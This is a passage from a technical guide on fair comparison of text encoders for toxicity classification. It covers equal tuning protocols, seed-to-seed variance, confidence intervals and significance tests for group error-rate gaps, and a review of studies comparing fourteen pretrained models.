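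Unequal tuning effort is worse, because it favours whichever system the researchers care about. Suppose an encoder's development score varies across settings with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten trials is then expected to score about 1.5 points above the average, and the best of 600 about 3 points above. An encoder with one recipe gets none of that benefit. *SMARTER* (2025) shows the usual pattern in published work. It gives ModernBERT one fixed recipe of four epochs, while its tables for the new method list separately chosen learning rates and epoch counts for each dataset and amount of training data.

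Researchers can also tune a baseline extensively and still select it badly. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) describes 600 search trials for a large ModernBERT, which makes it a far stronger baseline than most. But the search maximised average F1 on the same ten benchmarks the study reports results on, so the baseline's score is too high by an unknown amount.

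Sometimes the training data differ as well. *When to Invoke* (2026) measures four models before and after a fairness method: HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen, HateBERT fine-tuned on ISHate (another hate speech dataset), DeBERTa fine-tuned on ISHate, and RoBERTa fine-tuned on ToxiGen. The mixture does little harm to the before-and-after comparisons, but a ranking of the four "before" scores would mostly reflect differences between the training sets.

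Differences between good encoders tend to be small when researchers hold everything else equal. *ToxiGAN* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 77.8 for ModernBERT and 78.6 for DeBERTa-v3, with five runs each under the same protocol. Adding machine-written toxic examples to the training data raised ModernBERT's score by 1.2 points and DeBERTa-v3's by 1.6, both more than the 0.8-point gap between the encoders.

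### A protocol for a like-for-like comparison

A good model for tuning comes from work on a different kind of classifier. For *Beyond Hate* (2026), researchers fine-tuned generative models that read images and text. Each model got the same space of 18 configurations, the same tuning budget and the same training and validation texts. They chose each winner by its F1 on the validation texts and then ran it with five seeds. Adapted to encoders and to group gaps, the procedure is:

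1. Remove duplicate texts, then split the data once into training, development and test sets, and use that split for every encoder. If the dataset has an official split, use it. Check that the development and test sets contain enough toxic and harmless texts from each group.
2. Give every encoder the same head. A single linear layer is a sound default when all the layers train.
3. Start from the same raw comments and prepare them as each encoder's makers did. Set the length limit high enough that it cuts almost nothing, and report the share of comments cut for each encoder.
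4. Run the same number of trials per encoder over the same ranges, covering at least the learning rate, batch size, number of epochs and warm-up share. If one encoder's best value lies at the edge of a range, widen the range for all of them.
5. Write down the selection rule before the first run, for instance the highest macro F1 on the development set, and apply it to every epoch and every trial without exceptions. Class weighting is either on for all encoders or a setting in the search for all of them.
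6. Train the winning settings again with new seeds. Report every run, and count the collapsed ones (a macro F1 near $m/(1+m)$ gives them away) instead of dropping them. An encoder that fails in one run out of five is harder to use, and an average over the other four hides this.
7. Set the decision threshold on the development set by one rule for all encoders, such as the threshold with the best macro F1 or the one that wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless comments. Then freeze it.
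8. Use the test set once, at the end, and compute F1 and the group gaps from the same flags.

Khurana and colleagues trained 60 classifiers in about 90 hours on an ordinary graphics card, or an hour and a half each. At that speed, 18 trials and five repeats take about 35 hours per encoder, which is manageable. A developer with less time should cut the number of trials equally for every encoder and use most of the remaining trials to tune the learning rate, because a bad value can ruin a run completely.

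## Repeating runs and testing whether a difference is real

Even when a developer trains every encoder on equal terms, the resulting classifiers almost never get identical scores, so the developer has to decide whether a difference could be due to chance. Chance affects the scores in two ways. The random seed fixes the initial weights of the classification head and the order of the training comments, so training again with a new seed gives a different classifier. The test set is a sample of the comments the classifier could be used on, and another sample would give different error rates. Reducing both effects takes more training runs as well as a larger test set.

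*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Zhou, Savova and Wang, 2025) cites a review of 85 language-processing papers, more than half of which used random seeds in a risky way. Twenty-four of the 85 relied on a single fixed seed.

### How precise a group gap is

If a classifier's true false positive rate for a group is $r$ and the test set has $n$ harmless comments about that group, the measured rate has a standard error of $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. A gap is the difference between two measured rates, so its 95 percent interval is

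$$\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_g(1-r_g)}{n_g}+\frac{r_c(1-r_c)}{n_c}},$$

with $g$ for the group and $c$ for the comparison set. When the comparison set is very large, the second term hardly matters.

In the earlier worked example of the metrics, the test set had 800 harmless comments that mention religion, and the classifier built on encoder A flagged 10 percent of them. The standard error of that rate is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9/800} = 0.0106$, so the 5-point gap is accurate to about 2 points either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many comments. With only 80 such comments, the margin would be about 6.6 points, which is larger than the gap.

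The same calculation for both encoders and both error rates gives:

| | Gap in FPR | 95% interval | Gap in TPR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder A | +0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| Encoder B | +0.16 | 0.13 to 0.19 | +0.07 | 0.01 to 0.13 |

The false positive gaps are clearly above zero for both encoders. The true positive gaps depend on only 200 toxic comments about religion, and encoder A's could easily be zero. Macro F1 uses all 10,000 comments and is 0.840 ± 0.011 for either encoder, by the usual large-sample approximation. The margin of error on A's true positive gap is six times as large.

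Test sets are often too small to show whether a difference is real. Ethayarajh (2020, *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*) gives the example of a system that is 5 percent more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes. To call it biased with 95 percent confidence, one would need a dataset 3.8 times the size of WinoBias, then the largest one made to measure bias.

These intervals also assume that the comments are independent. Fifty replies in one thread share a topic and often vocabulary, so they provide less information than fifty comments from fifty threads, and an interval that accounts for this is wider.

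Another common method is the bootstrap, which draws new test sets from the original at random, with replacement, and measures how much the result varies. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that bootstrap intervals are unreliable for extremely small groups. For example, if a classifier catches all 20 toxic comments in a group, every resample also has a true positive rate of 1, so the bootstrap interval has zero width. An exact 95% binomial interval runs from 0.83 to 1.

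### Why a fair classifier still shows a gap

The equalized odds gap is the larger of two absolute values, and absolute values can't cancel out. Imagine a perfectly fair classifier that in the long run catches 80 percent of toxic comments and wrongly flags 5 percent of harmless ones, whatever they are about. On a finite test set its two measured gaps, $X$ and $Y$, will each miss zero by a little. For any two numbers,

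$$\max(|X|,|Y|) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|X+Y| + |X-Y|\right).$$

If $X$ and $Y$ are independent and follow bell curves around zero with standard errors $\sigma_T$ and $\sigma_F$, then $X+Y$ and $X-Y$ both have variance $\sigma_T^2+\sigma_F^2$. The average absolute value of such a bell curve is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation, so

$$E[EO_{max}] = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}\left(\sigma_T^2+\sigma_F^2\right)}.$$

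With 200 toxic and 800 harmless comments about religion and the comparison set from the example, a fair classifier would produce an equalized odds gap of 2.6 points. With a tenth as many comments about religion, the gap would be about 7.5 points. A reported gap of 0.07 (7 points) for a group that small is therefore roughly what a fair classifier would produce.

Reporting the worst gap among many groups makes sampling noise a bigger problem. If a classifier's true false positive rate is 0.10 for every group and the test set has ten groups with 80 harmless comments each, the largest of the ten absolute gaps will still average about 6.3 percentage points.

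Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this upward bias for several common summaries of group differences, including the largest deviation from the average, and showed it by simulation for others, including the gap between the best and worst groups. The upward bias grows when the same number of people is divided into more groups, so a classifier can look more unequal across 40 languages than across 15 age bands when the true inequality is the same. This is most likely to mislead when comparing religion with race, or one dataset with another. For two encoders tested on the same comments, the upward bias is similar, though it is usually larger for the less accurate one because its error rates vary more from sample to sample.

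For one summary, the variance of the group rates $Y_k$, the bias has a simple form. With $K$ groups, true rates $\mu_k$ and standard errors $\sigma_k$,

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \sigma_k^2,$$

so subtracting an estimate of the last term removes it. The obvious next step, bootstrapping the corrected figure, goes wrong, because each resample adds the sampling noise a second time. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with true rates spread from 0.1 to 0.9. The nominal 95 percent interval contained the true variance in 15 percent of trials without any correction, in 68 percent with the single correction, and in 95 percent after they subtracted the extra noise as well. On a census dataset used to predict income, the uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rate between racial groups and between age groups. The corrected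 intervals included zero.

A permutation test avoids the bias when the tester only needs to know whether a gap is larger than chance would produce. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026) uses one for equalized odds in clinical risk models, on synthetic data. For a toxicity classifier, a tester would shuffle the group labels separately within the toxic and the harmless comments, recompute the equalized odds gap, and repeat this a few thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one. The comparison is valid because the shuffled gaps have the same upward bias as the real one.

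### What a new seed does to F1 and to a gap

Suppose the developer fine-tunes encoder A again with a new seed. The new classifier misses 20 toxic comments about religion that the old one caught, and catches 20 toxic comments on other topics that the old one missed. The totals are the same, so accuracy, F1 and macro F1 don't change. But the true positive rate for religion drops from 0.75 to 0.65, the rate for other comments rises from 0.80 to 0.82, and the gap grows from −0.05 to −0.17.

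Baldini and colleagues found that the large DeBERTa model's equalized odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 across seeds, while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80.

Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) give the most detailed count of toxicity verdicts that change between runs, in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*. They took a large RoBERTa that other researchers had already trained on toxic language and fine-tuned it for ten epochs on 4,601 human-rated ToxiGen statements. They did this 40 times, changing only the seed and using one set of hyperparameters chosen in a 60-trial search. All 40 runs had test accuracies between 83.4 and 86.8 percent. They kept the 35 runs whose performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of a published reference model. They did the same with RoBERTa-base on 100,000 Jigsaw comments, keeping 18 of 20 runs.

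They used two measures. **Arbitrariness** is the share of texts on which at least two of the runs disagree. **Pairwise disagreement** is the share of pairs of runs that disagree, averaged over the texts. If $k_i$ of the $M$ runs flag text $i$,

$$\text{arbitrariness} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[0 < k_i < M\right], \qquad \text{pairwise disagreement} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{2k_i(M-k_i)}{M(M-1)}.$$

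| Test texts | Arbitrariness, ToxiGen runs (35) | Pairwise disagreement, ToxiGen runs | Arbitrariness, Jigsaw runs (18) | Pairwise disagreement, Jigsaw runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 28.6% | 6.8% | 15.4% | 4.3% |
| DynaHate | 34.1% | 8.4% | 21.8% | 6.0% |
| Social Bias Frames | 35.7% | 8.7% | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| HateXplain | 31.9% | 8.0% | 29.6% | 8.5% |
| All four | 34.2% | 8.4% | 23.9% | 6.9% |

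DynaHate consists of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers.

Arbitrariness grows with the number of runs, so the gap between 34.2 and 23.9 percent does not show that the Jigsaw runs are much more stable. If each run flags a text with probability 0.05, the chance that $M$ runs do not all agree on it is $1 - 0.05^M - 0.95^M$, which is 10 percent for two runs, 60 percent for 18 and 83 percent for 35. The expected pairwise disagreement is $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$ for any number of runs. The pairwise disagreements of 8.4 and 6.9 percent are therefore the figures to compare, and the difference between them is fairly small. The 8.4 percent means that retraining the ToxiGen classifier with a new seed changes about one verdict in twelve on these texts.

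Three of the four test sets came from datasets that neither group of runs was trained on, which raises the share of texts with conflicting verdicts. The reference model for the ToxiGen runs scored 83 percent on ToxiGen but only 58 percent on DynaHate and 68 percent on HateXplain, where always answering "toxic" would score about 59. A classifier that is close to guessing will give different answers after retraining. The results for the ToxiGen runs on ToxiGen are probably the fairest guide to ordinary use, and even there 28.6 percent of texts got conflicting verdicts. Filtering the runs by accuracy made little difference, since keeping all 40 raised each dataset's arbitrariness by a percentage point or less.

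For comparison, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on SST-2, a sentence-sentiment task, and pairs of runs agreed on an average of 98.1 percent of sentences. Sentiment is an easier task with far more training examples.

The conflicting verdicts were more common for texts targeting some groups than others. In the ToxiGen runs, Gomez and colleagues found them on about 35 percent of texts aimed at LGBTQ people and 30 percent of texts aimed at women or men. In the Jigsaw runs, they were about twice as common on texts about race as on texts about women or men. The researchers call this discriminatory because the random seed determines the verdict more often for some subjects than for others. However, the groups are not equally represented in the four datasets, so part of the difference may come from the datasets themselves.

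Runs disagreed more on texts that had divided the human annotators, but they also disagreed on texts the annotators had labeled unanimously. Where the ToxiGen runs conflict, the split is on average 14 percent against 86 percent, so Gomez and colleagues overstate the usual case when they compare the classifier to a judge who flips a coin. They mention a majority vote over several runs as a remedy, which would give many of these texts the same label each time but multiply the computation.

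### Data order and small groups

A seed controls both the initial weights and the data order, so an experiment has to vary them separately to tell which one matters. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) did this in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, using small networks with one hidden layer. Their main task was predicting from census data whether someone has a high income, and they compared women with men. They trained 50 networks with the same data order but different initial weights, and 50 with the same initial weights but different data orders, and tracked the average odds gap over 300 epochs.

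When the data order was fixed, the gap rose and fell from epoch to epoch in nearly the same way in every run, with an average correlation between runs of 0.94. When the initial weights were fixed instead, the correlation was 0.04. The pattern held for a second census task, for photographs of celebrities, and for other batch sizes and learning rates. F1 stayed fairly stable throughout.

Ganesh and colleagues traced the effect to under-represented groups. High-income women were the rarest combination of sex and income in the training data, and the share of them whose predicted label changed at least once during training was almost twice that of any other combination. The last few batches in training also strongly influence the result. By training finished networks for one more epoch and choosing which examples came last, the researchers could shift accuracy from one group to another with little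 loss in overall accuracy.

Toxic comments about a small group are the same kind of rare combination in toxicity data. Fine-tuning BERT also starts from pretrained weights and initialises only a small head at random, so data order could well cause most of the variation between runs there too. Nobody has shown this as carefully for toxicity classifiers, and the result may not carry over from a network with 64 hidden units to one with 110 million weights.

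Ganesh and colleagues propose measuring gaps across the epochs of a single run instead of repeating training, which would save a great deal of computation. In their experiments, the gaps at epochs 100 to 300 of one run had nearly the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. The method depends on a long stretch of epochs after accuracy has settled. An encoder such as BERT fine-tuned for three epochs has no such stretch, so a developer should not rely on the method in that case.

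### Twenty-five copies of BERT

Pretraining also depends on a random seed. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT-base that differ only in their seed. Masud and colleagues later drew on these copies.

Sellam and colleagues used the copies to study gender bias in coreference, the task of deciding which noun a pronoun refers to. The test has 720 sentences about 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between a system's leaning towards male or female pronouns for each occupation and the real proportion of women in that occupation. Accuracy was nearly the same for all copies, at 62.6 ± 1.2 percent, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one copy could have found BERT nearly unbiased or badly biased, depending on the copy.

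They then pretrained each copy further on text with the gendered pronouns swapped, which lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26. The ranges before and after overlapped, but the drop was clear in a paired comparison of each copy with its earlier version (p = 0.001).

Next they pretrained 25 new copies from scratch on swapped text and compared them with the copies that had only the extra pretraining. The correlation fell further, from 0.256 to 0.192. Whether this counts as a real improvement depends on which kind of chance the test includes:

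| What the test resampled | p-value |
|---|---|
| Pretraining seeds only | 0.005 |
| Test occupations only | 0.053 |
| Both | 0.132 |

Anyone who reported only the top row would have announced a significant improvement.

### Seed spread against test-set error

Most studies that give an interval for a gap calculate it from the test set of a single run, which leaves out variation between runs. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) measured that variation in a speech recognition model rather than a text classifier. They adapted the model with six seeds and tracked the share of words it got wrong for each ethnic group. For Black speakers, the worst-served group, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, 2.7 times the 1.76-point width of the bootstrap interval for one run. The true ratio is probably larger, since six runs seldom include the extremes of their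 distribution.

The overall error rates of these runs were within 0.04 points of each other on test recordings similar to the training data, so none of them was a failed run. In a grid of nine runs that varied the seed and the degree of audio compression, the seed accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the main fairness measure and compression for 8 percent. Compression mattered more for the gaps by age and gender.

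One check separated variation due to the choice of test recordings from variation due to the training seed. Enlarging a test set of accented speech from 2,333 recordings to 8,998 made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. With 960 hours of training speech instead of 460, however, the seed had a larger effect than compression on 6 of 30 combinations of group and measure, down from 23.

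### How many runs

If a measure has standard deviation $\sigma$ across seeds and the true difference between two encoders is $\delta$, the number of runs per encoder needed to detect the difference four times out of five, at the 5 percent level, is about

$$S \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

This reproduces the seed counts that Ginjala and colleagues list for their measures. Some plausible values for toxicity classifiers are:

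| Measure | Standard deviation across seeds | Difference to detect | Runs per encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro F1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 4 |
| Macro F1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 16 |
| A group gap | 0.03 | 0.05 | 6 |
| A group gap | 0.03 | 0.02 | 36 |

With the spread that Masud and colleagues found on OLID, about 0.024 with a frozen encoder, detecting a two-point difference in F1 would take 23 runs per encoder. The formula somewhat underestimates the runs needed when that number is small, and $\sigma$ is only a rough estimate when it comes from five or six runs. If each encoder is run only once, their scores must differ by more than $2.77\sigma$ to exceed ordinary seed variation. For a group gap with $\sigma = 0.03$, that is more than 8 points.

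Three seeds, a common choice, are too few to show that a small improvement is real. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025), which studied small image and news classifiers, concludes that with three seeds a gain of one or two points is too weak to call significant, and that five or more seeds give a test reasonable power. *Perplexity Predicts Protection* (2026) points out that with five pairs the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a popular test for paired results, can never reach 0.05, because its smallest possible two-sided p-value is $2/2^5 = 0.0625$. Six pairs are enough. A t-test can reach 0.05 with five pairs, but it assumes that the differences are roughly normal.

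Beyond a certain point more seeds stop helping, because the test set sets a floor. If the seed and the test sample contribute separately, the standard error of a gap averaged over $S$ runs is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{seed}^2}{S} + \sigma_{test}^2}.$$

Encoder A's true positive gap has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points from the test set and a standard deviation of 3 points across seeds. The 95 percent interval is therefore ±8.7 points for one run, ±7.0 for the mean of five and ±6.6 for the mean of 25. After five runs, labelling more toxic comments about religion would narrow the interval more than training again.

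### Testing many groups

Testing a classifier on more groups raises the chance of finding a gap that isn't real. With ten groups, if all the true gaps are zero and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one test is significant at the 5 percent level is $1 - 0.95^{10} = 0.40$. Testing true and false positive rates separately doubles the number of tests and raises that chance to 0.64. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) therefore treats flagging unfairly served groups as a multiple-testing problem.

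The usual correction is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its place in the order, and flags that group and all those before it. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the rest are above 0.05. An uncorrected test flags five groups. The first five Benjamini-Hochberg limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags three. The stricter Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, flags two.

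Correcting for multiple comparisons doesn't fix a test that gives inaccurate p-values. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) simulated audits of 26 groups with about 38 observations each and combined the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with each of four tests. Two of the tests still flagged far too many fair groups because their p-values were too small at that sample size.

A group that no test flags may also have a gap. Roy and colleagues compare each gap with the smallest one the test could have detected for that group, which is about 2.8 standard errors. At a false positive rate of 0.10, this minimum is about 3 percentage points for a group with 800 harmless comments and 9 points for a group with 80. In their synthetic data, the number of significant results for a patient attribute had a rank correlation of 0.56 with its raw gap and 0.78 with the gap divided by this minimum.

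In large groups, even trivial gaps become statistically significant. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* therefore also tests whether a gap exceeds a stated tolerance. Encoder A's false positive gap is 0.05, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.07, so it is clearly above zero, but the data don't show that it exceeds a tolerance of 0.04.

### A testing procedure

The procedure below continues the like-for-like protocol once each encoder has its final settings. Its resampling follows the Multi-Bootstrap, which Sellam and colleagues designed for their 25 copies and which also works for fine-tuning seeds.

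1. Fine-tune each encoder with at least five new seeds, or ten if the group gaps will decide the choice. Fix the list of seeds in advance and vary the data order along with the head's initial weights.
2. Save the score and the verdict of every run on every test comment, together with the toxicity and group labels. All the later steps need only this table.
3. For each run, compute macro F1 and the signed gaps in true and false positive rate for each group. Report the mean, the standard deviation and the full range over runs. Average the signed gaps before taking absolute values. Gaps of +0.04, −0.03, +0.02, −0.04 and +0.01 average zero, while their absolute values average 0.028 and suggest a consistent bias that isn't there.
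4. Draw a bootstrap sample. Pick as many runs as there are, with replacement, separately for each encoder. Then pick test comments with replacement from within each of the four categories (toxic or harmless, in the group or not), and use the same picked comments for both encoders. If many comments come from the same threads, pick whole threads instead.
5. Compute the average F1 and the average gaps of the picked runs on the picked comments, and subtract one encoder's figures from the other's. Repeat steps 4 and 5 at least 1,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the differences is the interval.
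6. Use exact intervals for any group with only a few dozen toxic or harmless comments, and list the smallest detectable gap for every group.
7. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all the group tests together, including the ones that came out uninteresting.

Testing both encoders on the same comments gives a narrower interval for the difference between them, because their classifiers make many of the same errors. Suppose that, of 800 harmless comments about religion, A's classifier flags 80 and B's flags 160, with 70 flagged by both. The interval for the difference in false positive rate is ±2.4 points if the calculation accounts for this overlap, and ±3.5 points if it treats the two rates as coming from different comments.

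Seeds are harder to pair. *When +1% Is Not Enough* advises training both models on the same seeds, which makes sense for two versions of one model. But BERT and RoBERTa runs with the same seed share at most a data order, and Sellam and colleagues recommend picking each model's runs independently when the models don't come from the same pretrained copy. This makes the interval slightly too wide unless the shared seed pushes the two models in opposite directions, which they consider unlikely. With only five runs, the interval is too narrow instead, because the bootstrap underestimates the seed variance by about a fifth.

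Repeating fine-tuning with different seeds tests only the particular weights that the developer downloaded, which is usually enough for choosing an encoder. Testing a claim about BERT's pretraining recipe in general requires several separately pretrained copies. Five fine-tuning runs on each of the 25 copies don't give 125 independent results, because runs from the same copy resemble one another. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) avoids this problem by using one fine-tuning run per copy.

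The mean over runs describes the encoder, but the platform will deploy a single classifier. If the gap averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.04, about one run in 40 will have a gap of 0.13 or more, so the developer also has to measure the gap of the deployed run. The developer should choose that run on the development set, as with the training settings.

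## What changes when the English encoder changes

Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned 14 pretrained models on Civil Comments and on HateXplain. Theirs is probably the broadest comparison of English encoders on toxicity data that reports group gaps as well as performance.

| Size | Models, with millions of parameters |
|---|---|
| Small | ALBERT (12), MobileBERT (25), SqueezeBERT (51), DistilBERT (66) |
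| Regular | BERT (110), ELECTRA (110), Funnel-Transformer (117), GPT-2 (117), RoBERTa (125), DeBERTa (140) |
| Large | ELECTRA-large (335), BERT-large (340), RoBERTa-large (355), DeBERTa-large (400) |

All of these are encoders except GPT-2, a decoder, which builds each token's vector only from the tokens before it. MobileBERT and SqueezeBERT are compact relatives of BERT, and Funnel-Transformer shortens the sequence of vectors as it passes through the layers.

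### Fourteen models on two datasets

Civil Comments supplied 1.44 million comments for training and 97,320 for testing, and HateXplain supplied 15,383 and 1,924. The groups were the broad ones described earlier (religion, race and gender), except that the gender group in HateXplain covers only men and women.

Baldini and colleagues did little tuning. They used the standard Hugging Face classifier code, tried learning rates of 0.000002 and 0.00002, trained for one to three epochs, and kept the version with the highest accuracy on the development set. The large models tended to collapse at the higher rate. On Civil Comments, the researchers trained the large models for only one epoch to keep each run under 24 hours, so large and small models on that dataset differ in training as well as size.

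Accuracy is a weak selection criterion on data as imbalanced as Civil Comments, but for most models, selecting by accuracy made little difference to balanced accuracy. The exceptions were GPT-2 and SqueezeBERT, which could have gained up to two points of balanced accuracy under a different selection rule.

Balanced accuracy varied less than the group gaps on both datasets. The equalized odds gap differed between the best and the worst model by 0.10 on Civil Comments and 0.15 on HateXplain. A developer who picked a model by accuracy alone could have ended up with a gap anywhere in those ranges.

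The best encoder varied with the dataset and the group, so these results don't suggest a generally fair encoder that a developer could pick in advance. ELECTRA-large had the best combination of performance and gap for religion on Civil Comments. For race on the same data, SqueezeBERT was among the best, with a gap similar to RoBERTa's and less than half the parameters, although RoBERTa had better balanced accuracy. DistilBERT was the best for religion on HateXplain.

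### How much of that is the seed

Baldini and colleagues then trained each model with 11 seeds. On Civil Comments, a model's equalized odds gap varied by up to 0.05 across seeds. On HateXplain, it varied by about 0.15 for most models and more for some. DeBERTa-large varied the most, with a gap for religion on HateXplain that ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 while its balanced accuracy stayed between 0.79 and 0.80. The seed alone could therefore give it one of the best or one of the worst gaps in the comparison.

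A gap can move this far partly because it depends on few test posts. HateXplain has 468 test posts about religion. If about 41 percent of them are harmless, as in the dataset as a whole, that is roughly 190 posts, and changing the verdicts on only 36 of them would move the false positive rate by 19 points. In the full test set of 1,924 posts, changes on other posts can easily mask those 36.

These seed ranges can be used to test whether the 14 models really differ. The range of 11 draws from a normal distribution averages about 3.2 standard deviations, so a seed range of 0.15 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.047. The range of 14 draws averages 3.4 standard deviations, so if 14 models had exactly the same long-run gap and each were trained once, their measured gaps would span about 0.16 by chance. The 14 real models spanned 0.15 on HateXplain, which is no evidence that the encoders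 differ.

On Civil Comments, by contrast, some of the models probably do have different gaps. The largest seed range Baldini and colleagues saw, 0.05, gives a standard deviation of 0.016. With that much variation, 14 models that differed only in seed would span about 0.05, but the real ones spanned 0.10. The calculation doesn't identify which models differ, and the differences may come from the unequal training.

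It also matters for anyone planning a comparison. By the usual formula for two encoders, finding a true difference of 0.05 in the gap would take about 14 runs each on HateXplain and two on Civil Comments. (Two runs are too few to estimate the spread itself, so five remains a sensible minimum.)

Performance can also be unstable. Baldini and colleagues tried BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on tweets, on HateXplain, which consists partly of tweets. Over 11 seeds, BERTweet had both the highest and the lowest accuracy of any model, 4.5 points apart, whereas the other models each varied by about one point. Its gap for religion varied by 0.12. With only one seed, a good result could have been mistaken for strong evidence in favor of pretraining on social media text.

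### More training data

To measure the effect of the amount of labelled data, Baldini and colleagues fine-tuned the models on fractions of each training set and tested them on the full test set. Each larger fraction contained the smaller ones, as would happen if more comments were collected over time. Each result is the average of eleven runs with different seeds, excluding the few that collapsed (at most five per dataset across all 14 models).

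On Civil Comments, accuracy levelled off early, but the gap for religion generally kept shrinking as the data grew. On HateXplain, accuracy was still rising when all the data was used, and the gap fluctuated without a clear trend. Baldini and colleagues suspect that training on HateXplain is less stable because the dataset is much smaller.

The Civil Comments result may be due to how few of the training comments mention religion: 50,748 of 1.44 million, or 3.5 percent. A model trained on a tenth of the data gets 144,000 comments, which is plenty for learning to recognize insults, but only about 5,000 of them mention religion, and most of those are harmless. More data would then keep improving performance on the rarer cases after performance on the common ones has leveled off. The experiment did not test this explanation, and it would not explain the HateXplain result, since a quarter of the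 posts there are about religion.

Whatever the cause, a developer who stops labelling comments when accuracy stops improving may be stopping too early for group fairness. An encoder's gap between groups depends on the amount of training data, so a gap measured after fine-tuning on 1.44 million comments is a poor guide to the same encoder's gap after fine-tuning on 10,000.

### Are larger models more biased?

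When Baldini and colleagues did their work, there were two opposite claims about how model size affects bias. They attribute to Bender and colleagues (2021) the claim that larger models pick up subtler correlations from huge, uncurated collections of text, and so may show more pronounced biases. In research on images, *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (2020) reports that making a network smaller can preserve its overall accuracy while reducing accuracy on rare kinds of example.

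Baldini and colleagues used the runs with different seeds to calculate the correlation between a model's size and its equalized odds gap. It was −0.357 on Civil Comments (p = 0.000005) and −0.188 on HateXplain (p = 0.017), so larger models tended to have smaller gaps, contrary to the first claim. Squaring the correlations shows that size is associated with 13 percent of the variation in the gap on Civil Comments and 3.5 percent on HateXplain. They conclude that size explains little, and that no general statement about size and fairness holds.

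The p-values overstate the evidence. The one for Civil Comments is about what 154 independent runs (14 models times 11 seeds) would give, but the 11 runs of each model all have the same size, so there are only 14 sizes to compare. With 14 independent points, a correlation must reach about 0.53 to be significant at the 5 percent level. Averaging each model's runs first would strengthen the correlation by removing seed noise, but on Civil Comments it would reach 0.53 only if seeds caused more than half of all the variation in the gap, which is hard to reconcile with the ranges above.

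The models also fall into two size groups, ten with 12 to 140 million parameters and four with 335 to 400 million, so the correlation largely compares the four larger models with the rest. On Civil Comments, those four also trained for only one epoch, so a weak tendency for them to have smaller gaps could reflect the shorter training just as well as the extra parameters.

The correlations are evidence against the claim that larger models are more biased, at least for this task and range of sizes. Their direction is consistent with the claim about compression, but they are too weak to support it. All 14 models are much smaller than current generative models, so the result may not apply to them.

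In a carefully controlled study, *Understanding the Effect of Model Compression on Social Bias*, Gonçalves and Strubell (2023) found more bias in larger models and after longer pretraining. They measured social bias in language models, not error rates on labelled comments. A model can encode stronger stereotypes after pretraining and still make errors at similar rates for different groups after fine-tuning. Elsafoury and colleagues used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT to study whether bias in the pretrained model predicts differences in error rates between groups.

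### Why the comparison can't name a cause

Baldini and colleagues acknowledge that the main limit of their study is that they did not vary architecture, number of parameters, training procedure and pretraining text separately. If RoBERTa's gap is smaller than BERT's, the reason could be that RoBERTa was pretrained on ten times as much text, that this text included news and web pages as well as books and Wikipedia, that it uses a different tokeniser, or that its training left out next-sentence prediction. Similarly, ELECTRA-large is larger than ELECTRA and was also pretrained on ten times as much text.

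While reading through the datasets, they found toxicity labels they disagreed with, so they expect the trends to hold better than the exact numbers. They studied only English texts and did not look at texts that mention several identities at once.

Pairs of related models come closer to isolating one factor. BERT and BERT-large share their architecture, objective and pretraining text, and differ mainly in size. Ramesh, Chavan and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study on the Impact of Model Compression Techniques on Fairness*, fine-tuned both on Jigsaw data and scored them with the group versions of AUC, combined over all identity groups. The BPSN AUC, which falls when harmless comments that mention a group outscore toxic comments that don't, was 0.934 for BERT and 0.922 for BERT-large. The larger model did worse, contrary to the correlations, but the difference is small and reported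 without any spread over seeds, so it mostly shows that the direction isn't settled.

### Shrinking a single encoder

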